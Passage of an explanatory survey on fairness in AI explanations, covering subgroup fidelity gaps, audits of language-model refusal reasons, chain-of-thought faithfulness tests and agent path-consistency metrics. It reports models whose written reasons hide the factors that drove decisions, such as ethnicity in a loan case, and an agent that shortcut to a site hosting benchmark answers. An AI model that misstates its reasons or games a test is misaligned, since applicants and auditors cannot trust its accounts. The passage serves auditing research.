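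To find out whether biased training data caused the gaps, the researchers trained two of the models from scratch on perfectly balanced sentence pairs. More than 80% of runs still showed a significant gap, so they concluded that the explanation methods themselves contribute to it. But balanced data does not guarantee that a model handles both genders the same way. A classifier can get every sentence right by looking for male words and labelling everything else female. Deleting "he" would then change its answer but deleting "she" would not, so even a perfect explanation would score differently for the two. The researchers also found that, for a given model, different explanation methods often favoured the same gender on the faithfulness measures, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the model.

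In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) tried to close the gap between groups through training. They used about 20,000 social media posts that annotators had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. For many posts, the annotators had also marked the words that justified the label. The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by how well it ranked the marked words above the others. They then averaged the scores for posts about each of eight groups, including women, refugees and Jewish people, and reported the difference between the highest and lowest averages.

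That worst-case gap was 0.08 for a standard model, BERT, and 0.06 for a stronger one, RoBERTa. (The paper's scores for BERT, 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees, imply a gap of 0.11.) With two additions to RoBERTa's training, the gap fell to 0.03. One trained the model to predict which words the annotators had marked. The other, adversarial debiasing, penalised the model when a second program could identify the group a post was about from the model's internal representation.

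| Training | Agreement with marked words | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| Labels and marked words | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| Labels and debiasing | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| All three | 0.59 | 0.030 |

Training on the marked words made the explanations more like human ones, but the gap narrowed mostly because of debiasing. The paper reports results from only one random seed, so differences as small as 0.006 may be noise.

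Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with human annotators, and Talukdar and colleagues warn against confusing it with faithfulness. Suppose a classifier flags any post that contains the word "refugees". A faithful explanation would highlight that word, but if the annotators had marked only the insults, it would get a low score despite accurately describing a bad model. An explanation that highlighted the insults would score well but misdescribe the model. A narrower gap in plausibility between subgroups therefore doesn't show that the explanations have become equally accurate.

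### Why one line fits some people better

In a hypothetical example, a lender has 800 majority and 200 minority applicants. On a chart with income along the bottom and debt up the side, its black box approves everyone below a boundary that climbs steeply at low incomes and then levels off. Most majority applicants are near the level part and most minority applicants are near the steep part. The surrogate can draw only one straight line. If it follows the level part, it gets 5% of the majority and 20% of the minority wrong, which is 40 + 40 = 80 people. If it follows the steep part, the rates are reversed and it gets 160 + 10 = 170 people wrong. A method that minimises total errors will therefore choose the line that fits the majority better.

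Group size matters here only because the model's decision boundary bends. If it were straight, one line would fit everyone, however small the minority. LIME fits a separate line for each person, so the majority cannot make the minority's lines less accurate, but a line will still fit badly for people near a bend.

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested possible causes on 20,000 simulated people so they could introduce one problem at a time. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks as the black boxes and explained them with LIME. The table shows the largest mean gap they found for the neural networks.

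| Problem introduced | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|
| The disadvantaged group is a small share of the training data | 1.6 |
| The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 |
| The training data omit part of the disadvantaged group's range (covariate shift) | 4.5 |
| A feature affects the outcome differently in the two groups (concept shift) | 27.6 |

A small sample of the disadvantaged group did little harm as long as it was representative. When the model had no access to group membership, the gap was about 0.2 points whether the group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. Leaving out part of the group's range was worse, because the model had to extrapolate to people unlike any in its training data.

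The gap was 27.6 points when the network's inputs left out group membership and 5.9 points when they included it. This is probably because another feature was so closely tied to group membership that the network could largely use it to apply a different rule to each group. That produces a sharply bent boundary, which a straight line describes poorly. Withholding a protected attribute from a model, a common precaution against discrimination, can therefore make its explanations less equally accurate across groups.

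LIME described the logistic regressions about equally well for both groups because the models were simple. The fidelity gap never exceeded 0.6 points under concept shift, even though the difference in the models' accuracy between the two groups grew with the shift. Equal fidelity therefore doesn't show that a model is equally accurate for both groups.

On the real income data, some of these effects reversed. Leaving out nationality reduced the neural network's gap from 8.3 to 7.0 points, and leaving out sex reduced it from 7.8 to 6.7. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes the real and simulated findings on concept shift and omitted variables as consistent. The simulations show what can cause a gap, but not what causes it in a particular dataset. Mhasawade and colleagues also tested only LIME, so other explanation methods may respond differently.

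When a language model turns SHAP values into prose for the people affected, unequally distributed features can also make the explanations less accurate for some subgroups. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models write such explanations for people who received adverse decisions in credit, education and employment. Certain feature values sometimes led the models to make plausible but false statements. For example, a model might describe a long loan as a drawback even where SHAP shows that it helped the applicant. If women more often had long loans, more women would get a false explanation, even from a model that did not receive their sex as an input. These gaps in accuracy disappeared with a language model that followed the SHAP values more closely.

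### Would a fairer black box close the gap?

In the audit by Balagopalan and colleagues, the largest fidelity gaps occurred on the income and bar-exam data, where the black boxes were also least fair. This suggested a connection, so the researchers retrained the bar-exam network to treat racial groups more alike. The gap between groups in its predicted pass rate fell from 14 to 9 points. The tree surrogate's mean gap in agreement fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but its AUROC gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

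Unfairness in the black box can't be the only cause. The logistic regression for intensive care predicted death at rates only about one point apart for men and women, yet it still had the 8.1-point AUROC gap.

Forcing a black box to be fair can also make the fidelity figures meaningless. When the researchers reduced the racial gap in predicted pass rates to about one percentage point, the network predicted that more than 99% of students would pass. A surrogate that always predicted a pass could match almost all of those predictions for every group without explaining any of them.

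### When does a gap cause harm?

Dai and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where a diagnostic model relies on irrelevant details such as the patient's postcode. The explanations reveal this for male patients, so doctors use their own judgment. For female patients, the explanations wrongly indicate that the model relies on fever and heart rate, so doctors trust it and make more mistakes. The harm depends on how often the model is wrong and how much the explanations influence the doctor.

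In a hypothetical example, a model is wrong about 10 of every 100 patients of each sex, and its explanations are accurate for 95% of men and 80% of women. A doctor follows the model unless an explanation gives a reason not to. The doctor catches half of the model's errors when the explanations are accurate, but catches none and rejects a tenth of the correct predictions when they are inaccurate.

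| Per 100 patients | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors the doctor misses | 5.25 | 6.00 |
| Correct predictions the doctor rejects | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 5.70 | 7.80 |

A 15-point gap in the accuracy of explanations leads to a gap of about two points in the accuracy of decisions. Most of the gap in decisions comes from correct predictions that the doctor rejects, because the model is right far more often than it is wrong. If the doctor ignored the explanations, he or she would make 10 wrong decisions for each sex, which is more than either group has with the explanations.

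Balagopalan and colleagues simulated how fidelity gaps affect a law school admissions officer who sees a model's prediction and an explanation for it. Wider fidelity gaps led to wider gaps between men and women in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. They estimate that unequal explanations would cause over 200 wrong decisions among more than 60,000 applicants a year. But they assumed that explanations sway the officer, and they took the size of that effect from experiments on a different task. The simulation therefore gives a rough idea of the possible harm, not evidence that real officers behave this way. They call for studies with real users.

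A false reason in a refusal letter can harm the applicant even if it misleads no decision-maker. The applicant may spend a year paying off a debt that played no part in the refusal. Assessing this harm requires knowing how often each group receives a wrong reason, which fidelity doesn't measure directly.

### Equal for everyone, or better for the worst-served?

Balagopalan and colleagues expect that equalising fidelity across groups will often lower overall fidelity, just as some attempts to equalise predictive accuracy lower overall accuracy. In the lender's case, the straight line could have a slope between those of the level and steep parts of the boundary. Suppose it then matched 88% of decisions in each group. The table compares this line with the original and with a carelessly drawn one that fits no group well.

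| Surrogate | Majority | Minority | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the majority | 95% | 80% | 92% | 15 points |
| Middle course | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| Careless | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The careless line is as good as the middle one if judged only by the gap, although it helps nobody. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest choosing the explanation model with the highest fidelity for its worst-served group, which rules out the careless line. The middle line describes 16 more minority applicants correctly but 56 fewer majority applicants, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the explanations are for.

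The lender can avoid this choice by letting the surrogate's line bend once. The line could then follow both parts of the boundary and match perhaps 95% of decisions in each group, but the explanation would be more complicated. In tests on the intensive-care data, Balagopalan and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP explanations with fewer features had larger gaps between the sexes. Dai and colleagues likewise warn that if a model uses more information for one group, cutting that group's explanations to the same length as everyone else's could make them much less accurate.

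## Do a language model's written reasons hold up when only the person changes?

When a language model writes the lender's refusal letters, no formula links the text to the decision, so a tester can't measure fidelity as they would for a surrogate. The tester also needs separate tests for the letters' quality and their truthfulness. Suppose the model refuses both Emily Clark and Latoya Clark on the same finances. Emily's letter may be more detailed than Latoya's, which would be unfair even if everything in both letters were true. Or the letters may be equally detailed but both leave out the factor that decided the case.

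### Does each person get an equally good explanation?

In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gautam Veldanda compared the quality of five language models' explanations across 80 short scenarios, 20 each on hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each model received every scenario in two versions that differed only in a sign of the person's gender, race, age or religion, or a combination of these, which produced 400 pairs of explanations. Each scenario stated the decision, and the model only had to justify it. This kept the decision identical within a pair, but the results don't cover how models explain their own decisions.

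Veldanda measured each explanation's length, number of distinct reasons, tone, hedging (words such as "might" or "unclear") and reading level. To measure how far an explanation depends on the decision, Veldanda also had each model justify the opposite decision and used a program to score how much the two texts differed, where a low score suggests boilerplate.

| Measure | Average gap within a pair | Median gap |
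|---|---|---|
| Length, in words | 29.9 | 13.5 |
| Number of distinct reasons | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Tone, from −1 to +1 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Hedging, weighted score per 100 words | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Reading level, in US school grades | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Dependence on the decision | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The averages exceed the medians because a few pairs differed by a lot. Qwen3 32B had an average gap of 74 words, compared with 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B, and it sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. This may be because Veldanda capped replies at 512 tokens and, in some cases, the private reasoning that Qwen3 can write before its answer used up most of them.

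Veldanda also tried instructing the two models with the widest gaps either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Both instructions reduced the gap in dependence on the decision by 78% to 95%, but neither significantly narrowed the gaps in length, tone, hedging or reading level. Veldanda acknowledges that the reduction may not be a real improvement, because an instruction that made every explanation generic would also close the gap in dependence.

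### A gap that can never be zero

All the measures showed a significant gap, with p-values below 10⁻⁶². But Veldanda had removed the minus signs from the differences and then tested whether they were greater than zero. Any variation in wording passes that test. Suppose Emily's letters on four applications have 80, 95, 70 and 110 words, and Latoya's have 92, 83, 84 and 96. Latoya's are 12 words longer, 12 shorter, 14 longer and 14 shorter, so neither woman gets longer letters on average. The average gap without the minus signs is still 13 words.

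With 400 pairs, the smallest p-value this test can produce is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶⁷, which occurs whenever the two texts in every pair have different scores. The correction for multiple tests doubles that to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷, the published figure for tone and reading level. The p-values therefore show little more than that two texts are rarely identical.

The effect sizes have the same flaw. Veldanda divided the average gap by its standard deviation and classed results of 0.8 or more as large. If the texts differed only by random noise that followed a bell curve, this ratio would be about 1.3 however much noise there was, which is higher than any value in the paper.

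A separate, more informative table keeps the sign of each difference. It compares five pairs of groups on five measures, and four of the 25 comparisons are significant at the 5% level. Explanations about women were 17.3 words longer than those about men and gave 1.25 more reasons. Explanations about Muslims gave 1.55 fewer reasons than those about Christians and had a slightly higher reading level. Chance would produce about one significant result in 25, and the one exact p-value in the text, 0.032, would not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The religious comparison also uses only eight scenarios, each shown to five models. No difference by race was significant, and explanations about minority applicants were 2.2 words shorter on average. The average result does not match the paper's opening example, in which a Black woman gets a curt sentence and a White man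 a helpful paragraph.

The missing control is a second name from the same group. A tester could replace Emily with Anne, another name common among White women, and measure how much the letters change. Rerunning Emily's version would not be enough, because Veldanda set the temperature to zero, so reruns may match almost word for word, while any new name can lead to different text. If Emily's letters differ from Anne's as much as they differ from Latoya's, the difference from Latoya's probably has nothing to do with race. A signed test on many applications would then show whether Latoya's letters are more often the shorter ones.

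In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) reported the direction of the differences between groups. They sent 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, each under eight self-descriptions that varied age, gender and whether the person was born in the US. Neither model refused any request, so an audit of refusals would have found no difference. GPT-4 hedged more when advising younger men than older US-born women (p = 0.012 for US-born men). Llama's tone was less positive toward older immigrant women than toward younger immigrant men (p = 0.047).

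The hedging gap is small, with averages of 0.40 for the older women and 0.73 for the younger US-born men. The paper defines these as hedges per 100 words, but every average is a multiple of one thirtieth, as it would be if the researchers had counted hedges per reply over 30 replies to each group. If so, GPT-4 used 12 hedging expressions in total with the women and 22 with the men.

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues also collected only one reply per case from each model, and they made 224 comparisons without correcting for their number, so chance alone would produce about 11 significant results. They fairly call their findings exploratory. The mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues is better evidence that reasons can be unequal, because it compared thousands of pairs and Mistral-7B gave the uninformative reason "Other" far more often for one side of the pairs.

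### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

A model's written reasons can be the same for different people and still be false. Turpin and colleagues developed the usual test for false reasons in 2023. They added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and examined the models' chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. The models often followed the cues without mentioning them. On questions about social groups, they often justified a stereotyped answer without referring to the stereotype.

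Later researchers turned this into a standard procedure. The tester asks a question without a hint and then with one, keeps the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted one, and measures how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the procedure to two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

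In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 exam questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method and model family predicted them better than model size did. How much progress this shows depends largely on who reads the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young had three automated judges classify the same 10,276 cases.

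| Judge | All cases | Hints that someone favours an answer | Qwen3.5-27B, all hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 74.4% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Phrase search, then a panel of three language models | 82.6% | 97.3% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% | 68.3% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the second judge and seventh under the third. The phrase search counted any reference to the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason. Suppose a model writes that a professor suggested B, claims to work the problem out independently, and then chooses B. The phrase search would count that as an acknowledgment, but a strict reader would not. A figure such as DeepSeek-R1's 39% therefore can't be compared with one from another study unless both used the same judge.

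It also matters where the model acknowledges the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the model mentioned the hint in its private reasoning but not in the answer the user sees. It mentioned the hint in both in only 32.4% of cases. An auditor who reads the private reasoning might be satisfied with a lender's model whose letters never mention the deciding factor.

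Language models also leave details about people out of their stated reasons, as they do with exam hints. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) had language models recommend a physician and give reasons. It estimated from their choices that gender accounted for 3.0% of the total influence and ethnicity for 3.5%. Each appeared in at most 0.03% of the reasons, or about six of 21,143. Share of influence and rate of mention need not match, but anyone who relied on the stated reasons would have missed both effects.

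*Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) tested models on dilemmas with two rival proposals and swapped the genders of the proposers. Several models often changed their choice after the swap but labelled gender as having had no influence. Most of the sampled explanations gave the merits of the decision or a principle as the reason.

### A search for unmentioned factors

In all these tests, the researchers chose the cue. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that choice in *Biases in the Blind Spot* and tested seven models from 2025 as hiring screeners, loan officers and university admissions officers. The procedure for loans works as follows.

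1. A language model reads 30 applications, but not the decisions, and proposes factors that might matter, such as religion or formal writing. It also writes instructions for adding and removing each factor.
2. Another model edits applications in both directions. For religion, one version mentions a minority faith and the other a majority faith. A checker discards factors whose edits also change something else, which eliminated 42% of the candidates.
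3. The researchers drop any factor that the model under test already cites as a justification in more than 30% of its decisions on unedited applications.
4. The model under test reasons and decides on both versions. McNemar's test shows whether the flipped decisions favour one version.
5. An automated judge reads the reasoning in the flipped pairs. If it cites the factor as a justification in more than 30% of them, the researchers treat the factor as disclosed and drop it.

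The researchers apply the Bonferroni correction because they test many factors. They start with a small sample and double it at each stage to save money. Repeated checks raise the risk of a false positive, so early stages require much stronger evidence than later ones. They drop a factor once its chance of ever reaching significance falls below 1%.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. Most effects were between about three and five percentage points. The search recovered gender and race effects that Karvonen and Marks had found by hand on the same CVs. It also found factors a demographic audit would not have included. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, and both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Every gender effect favoured women and every racial or ethnic effect favoured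 minorities. The researchers use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, and leave it to the user to judge whether a factor is legitimate.

In the main example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants who mentioned a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than those who mentioned a majority one. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

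In another pair of applications, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 refused the loan and wrote that the income was implausible for a janitor and might indicate fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan and called the income strong. Each explanation would seem sensible to someone who had not read the other.

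### How many flips did religion cause?

Some decisions would have flipped without any edit, because the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and took one response per version. The citation rate of 12.4% therefore does not show that the model's explanations left out an actual influence of religion seven times out of eight.

The published results are enough to estimate how many flips may have been random. If *b* decisions flip in favour of the minority version and *c* flip the other way, then

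$$b-c=\text{effect}\times\text{number of pairs},\qquad \text{McNemar statistic}=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The effect gives the difference between the numbers of the two kinds of flip, and the p-value gives the test statistic. Dividing the squared difference by that statistic gives the total number of flips. The table shows rounded estimates of the flips for religion and for the ethnicity test that included the janitor.

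| | Religion | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 2,500 | 1,490 |
| Effect in favour of the minority version | 3.7 points | 6.0 points |
| Flips in favour of the minority version | 220 | 120 |
| Flips in favour of the majority version | 130 | 30 |
| Surplus as a share of all flips | 26% | 60% |
| Flips in which the reasoning cites the factor | 12.4% | 1.7% |

For religion, about 130 flips in each direction may be noise, and the edit may have caused only the 90 extra flips in one direction. If so, a model that cited religion whenever it changed the decision would cite it in about 26% of the flips. That is below the 30% threshold, so the procedure would still list this model as having an undisclosed bias. The observed 12.4% is about half of that 26%, a much smaller shortfall than it first appears. The 90 is a minimum, since religion could have helped some minority applicants and hurt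 others. The evidence on ethnicity is far stronger, because ethnicity must have mattered in at least 60% of the flips and the model almost never cited it.

### What the threshold and the judge decide

Arcuschin and colleagues checked whether the exact threshold matters. Models tended to cite a factor either very often or hardly ever. On the edited applications, only 8.2% of citation rates fell between 20% and 40%, so a somewhat different threshold would produce a similar list.

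The meaning of the threshold is more debatable. If a model cites religion in 35% of flips, the procedure classifies the factor as disclosed, even if religion affected nearly all of them. Disclosure also doesn't show that a model is fair. The search dropped one model's 20-percentage-point preference for local job candidates, a far larger effect than any on the final list, because the model openly discussed location.

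Grok 4.1 Fast showed no undisclosed bias in admissions, largely because it mentioned demographic details so often that 87% of the candidate factors were excluded before their influence was tested. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, which counts as citing the factor under the researchers' definition. A model that falsely denied being influenced by ethnicity could therefore pass as transparent, even though a false denial is worse than not mentioning ethnicity at all.

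The automated judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with the consensus of two researchers on 84 of the 100 explanations they labelled by hand. It mostly erred by finding citations where the humans found none, so the procedure probably misses some undisclosed factors. To test the whole procedure, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The procedure detected 85% of the secret preferences and correctly dropped all the open ones. In the cases it missed, the judge had wrongly counted ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the planted factor.

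About a third of the final effects have confidence intervals that include zero, which seems to contradict the strict significance test. The mismatch probably arises because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method meant for two separate groups of people, which ignores the matching and makes the intervals too wide.

### Does asking for reasons make the decision fairer?

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models decide more carefully when they have to justify themselves, using 18 models and 100 invented CVs for jobs in Singapore. Each altered CV left out the name and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. The models either compared each altered CV with the neutral original or scored every CV separately for a shortlist. They did each task with and without being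 asked to write two or three sentences of explanation before the verdict.

| Gap between the best- and worst-treated groups, from 0 to 1 | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two CVs | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Scoring for a shortlist | 0.063 | 0.072 |

The average gap grew slightly in both tasks, but some models improved while others got worse. None of the four tests for a consistent direction of change across models was significant. The results support the paper's modest conclusion that asking for explanations is not a reliable remedy better than the abstract's claim that it "may amplify bias". Each gap is a range across eight groups, so noise alone would keep it above zero. In most conditions, Chinese and Caucasian men ranked near the top and Malay and Indian women near the bottom, with or without explanations.

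Reasoning can change a model's decisions without changing the gap between groups. When Young and Matthews switched on reasoning in their pain-management audit, one Qwen model recommended a strong opioid about 30 percentage points less often, but no difference between groups changed significantly. With DeepSeek, the gap in opioid offers for Black women shifted by 11 points, just short of significance after correction (p = 0.058). The locally run models were tested on only six cases, too few for any such shift to reach significance. Audit results for a model that writes out its reasoning may therefore not apply when the same model gives only a decision.

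### Can incomplete reasons still be good evidence?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to treating every omitted hint as a sign of false reasoning. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, and a short text must leave most of it out. An explanation can therefore be incomplete without misdescribing the steps it includes.

The researchers tested this on three small models. In most settings, the standard hint test classified at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it left out the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that such tests have a weakness, because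 altered reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, about 90% of the time one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 explanations. They take this to suggest that single explanations are often incomplete. When the hint was in the question's formatting or metadata, generating more explanations hardly raised the chance that any of them mentioned it.

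Repeated attempts alone could account for the 90%. If each attempt has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. An auditor can generate 16 explanations, but an applicant gets one letter, which at that rate would omit the factor 87% of the time.

The janitor's loan shows why the distinction matters less in an audit for discrimination. The model's doubts about his income may have led to the refusal, but the explanation omits that the same income raised no doubts when the application gave a different ethnicity. That omission makes the explanation inadequate for checking whether ethnicity influenced the loan. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the general point that reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still leave out information that affected it.

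A stronger defence of written reasons is that they help people predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly patients, employees and bank customers. Five other models then saw the decision on the first case and predicted the decision on the second, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

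$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped about two to four points more than those written by a different model that had made the same decision. This suggests the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider could not work out from the case and the decision.

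But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could either continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. When Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes, however, explanations were more likely to mislead if the second person differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age.

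That result is encouraging, but the measure would barely detect a bias of the size that Arcuschin and colleagues found. If mentioning a minority religion raises the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, knowing this will change someone's predictions for very few applicants. An explanation can therefore score well for predicting decisions while omitting a factor that affects thousands of people in a large lending programme.

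The same gap may exist in US credit law. A lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and a factor worth 3.7 points might not be among them for any particular applicant. Each refusal letter could then meet that requirement even if the lender broke the separate ban on treating applicants differently because of religion. Submitting matched applications could reveal a violation that can't be found by reading the letters.

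## How are whole sequences of decisions compared?

A tester who submits matched loan applications and compares only the final decisions can miss differences in the steps before them. Suppose a lender's software agent approves both Emily Clark and Latoya Clark but asks only Latoya for payslips first. Latoya waits longer for her money, and some applicants in her position would give up.

A good final result can also hide a bad step. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller happened to be the right person, but a stranger who guessed the reference could have changed the booking the same way. In the team's own tests, reported in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent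 answering research questions often went straight to a website that hosted the answers, a shortcut that its final answers alone would not have revealed.

### Outcome, mix and order

To measure how much an agent's behaviour varies, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Their simplest measure covers only the outcome. If *p̂* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

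$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

and the overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. Four successes give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 and three give 0.04. A lender's auditor could use the share of runs that end in approval instead. The preprint used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task on which the runs were not unanimous, so its outcome scores aren't comparable with the current ones.

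With only five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time at random still averages a score of 0.2. A high score can also be uninformative, because an agent that gives five different wrong answers scores 1 for failing every time.

Two further measures compare the steps. One looks at the mix of actions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let *P(a)* be the share of one run's steps that are actions of type *a*, let *Q(a)* be the share in another run, and let *M* be the average of the two. Then

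$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}+\tfrac12\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

The result is 0 if the runs have the same mix and 1 if they have no type of action in common. The other measure takes order into account, using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other:

$$\hat d=\frac{\text{smallest number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

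Rabanser and colleagues average each distance over all pairs of runs and subtract it from 1, so that higher scores mean more similar paths.

Suppose the loan agent opens Latoya's credit file, checks her income, requests payslips and approves the loan. In another run, it requests the payslips first and then takes the other three actions in the same order. Both runs contain the same four actions, so the divergence is 0 and the mix score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, deleting the request and inserting it elsewhere, so the order score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The table adds a run with no payslip request.

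| Compared with: credit file, income, payslips, approve | Mix score | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Payslips, credit file, income, approve | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Credit file, income, approve | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The order score treats an earlier request as a bigger change than no request, although most applicants would care more about whether they have to find the payslips than about when. A tester can fix this by giving more weight to edits that add a burden. Timing still matters, because an agent that requests payslips before it opens the credit file can't be reacting to anything in the file.

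The mix score counts types of action, so it ignores settings such as how many months of payslips the agent requests. Treating requests for different periods as different actions would capture that difference, but doing the same for every setting would also count trivial variations.

### How much do identical runs differ?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so the agents may vary more in ordinary use.

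The tracker publishes separate τ-bench results for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2, Claude 3 Haiku and Google's models. The table shows their scores.

| Model | Tasks solved | Outcome score | Mix score | Order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
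| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

With 26 tasks, small differences between models may be due to chance. Still, a model that reaches the same outcome more often does not necessarily take more similar paths. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, has the highest outcome score in the table but the lowest mix score. Claude 3 Haiku's outcome score of 0.76 comes mostly from tasks it failed repeatedly.

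The scores also depend heavily on the task. GPT-5.5's order score is 0.82 on τ-bench but 0.53 on the tracker's GAIA leaderboard. Newer models aren't always more consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher order score on GAIA than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.71 against 0.61), even though it solves fewer tasks (52.5% against 76.2%). Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, a combined score that also covers robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success.

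Every mix score in the table is higher than the order score beside it. Rabanser and colleagues found the same across their models and called it a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents reliably choose similar actions but vary the order. The higher mix scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because under these definitions the mix score can never be lower than the order score. Turning one run into another always takes a share of edits at least as large as the difference in their mix. In the loan example, leaving out the payslip request gave a mix score of 0.86 and an order score of 0.75, although the remaining steps stayed in the same order. GPT-5.2's average scores round to the same two numbers. Comparing only runs with an identical mix would show how much the order itself varies.

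Variation can be useful. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with several ways to do a task may cope better with obstacles, and that a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time. They suggest leaving the path scores out of the total in such cases. A lender has more reason to want similar paths, because auditors have to follow them. But fairness does not require every applicant to go through the same steps. If Popoola and Sheppard's condition is extended from explanations to paths, the steps may vary at random as long as the applicant's name does not affect how often each path occurs.

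### Comparing groups instead of runs

Rabanser and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same task, not groups of people, and no published audit appears to have used their path measures on subgroups. Adapting them is straightforward. The tester runs each application several times as Emily and several times as Latoya, then compares the distances between the two names with the distances within each name:

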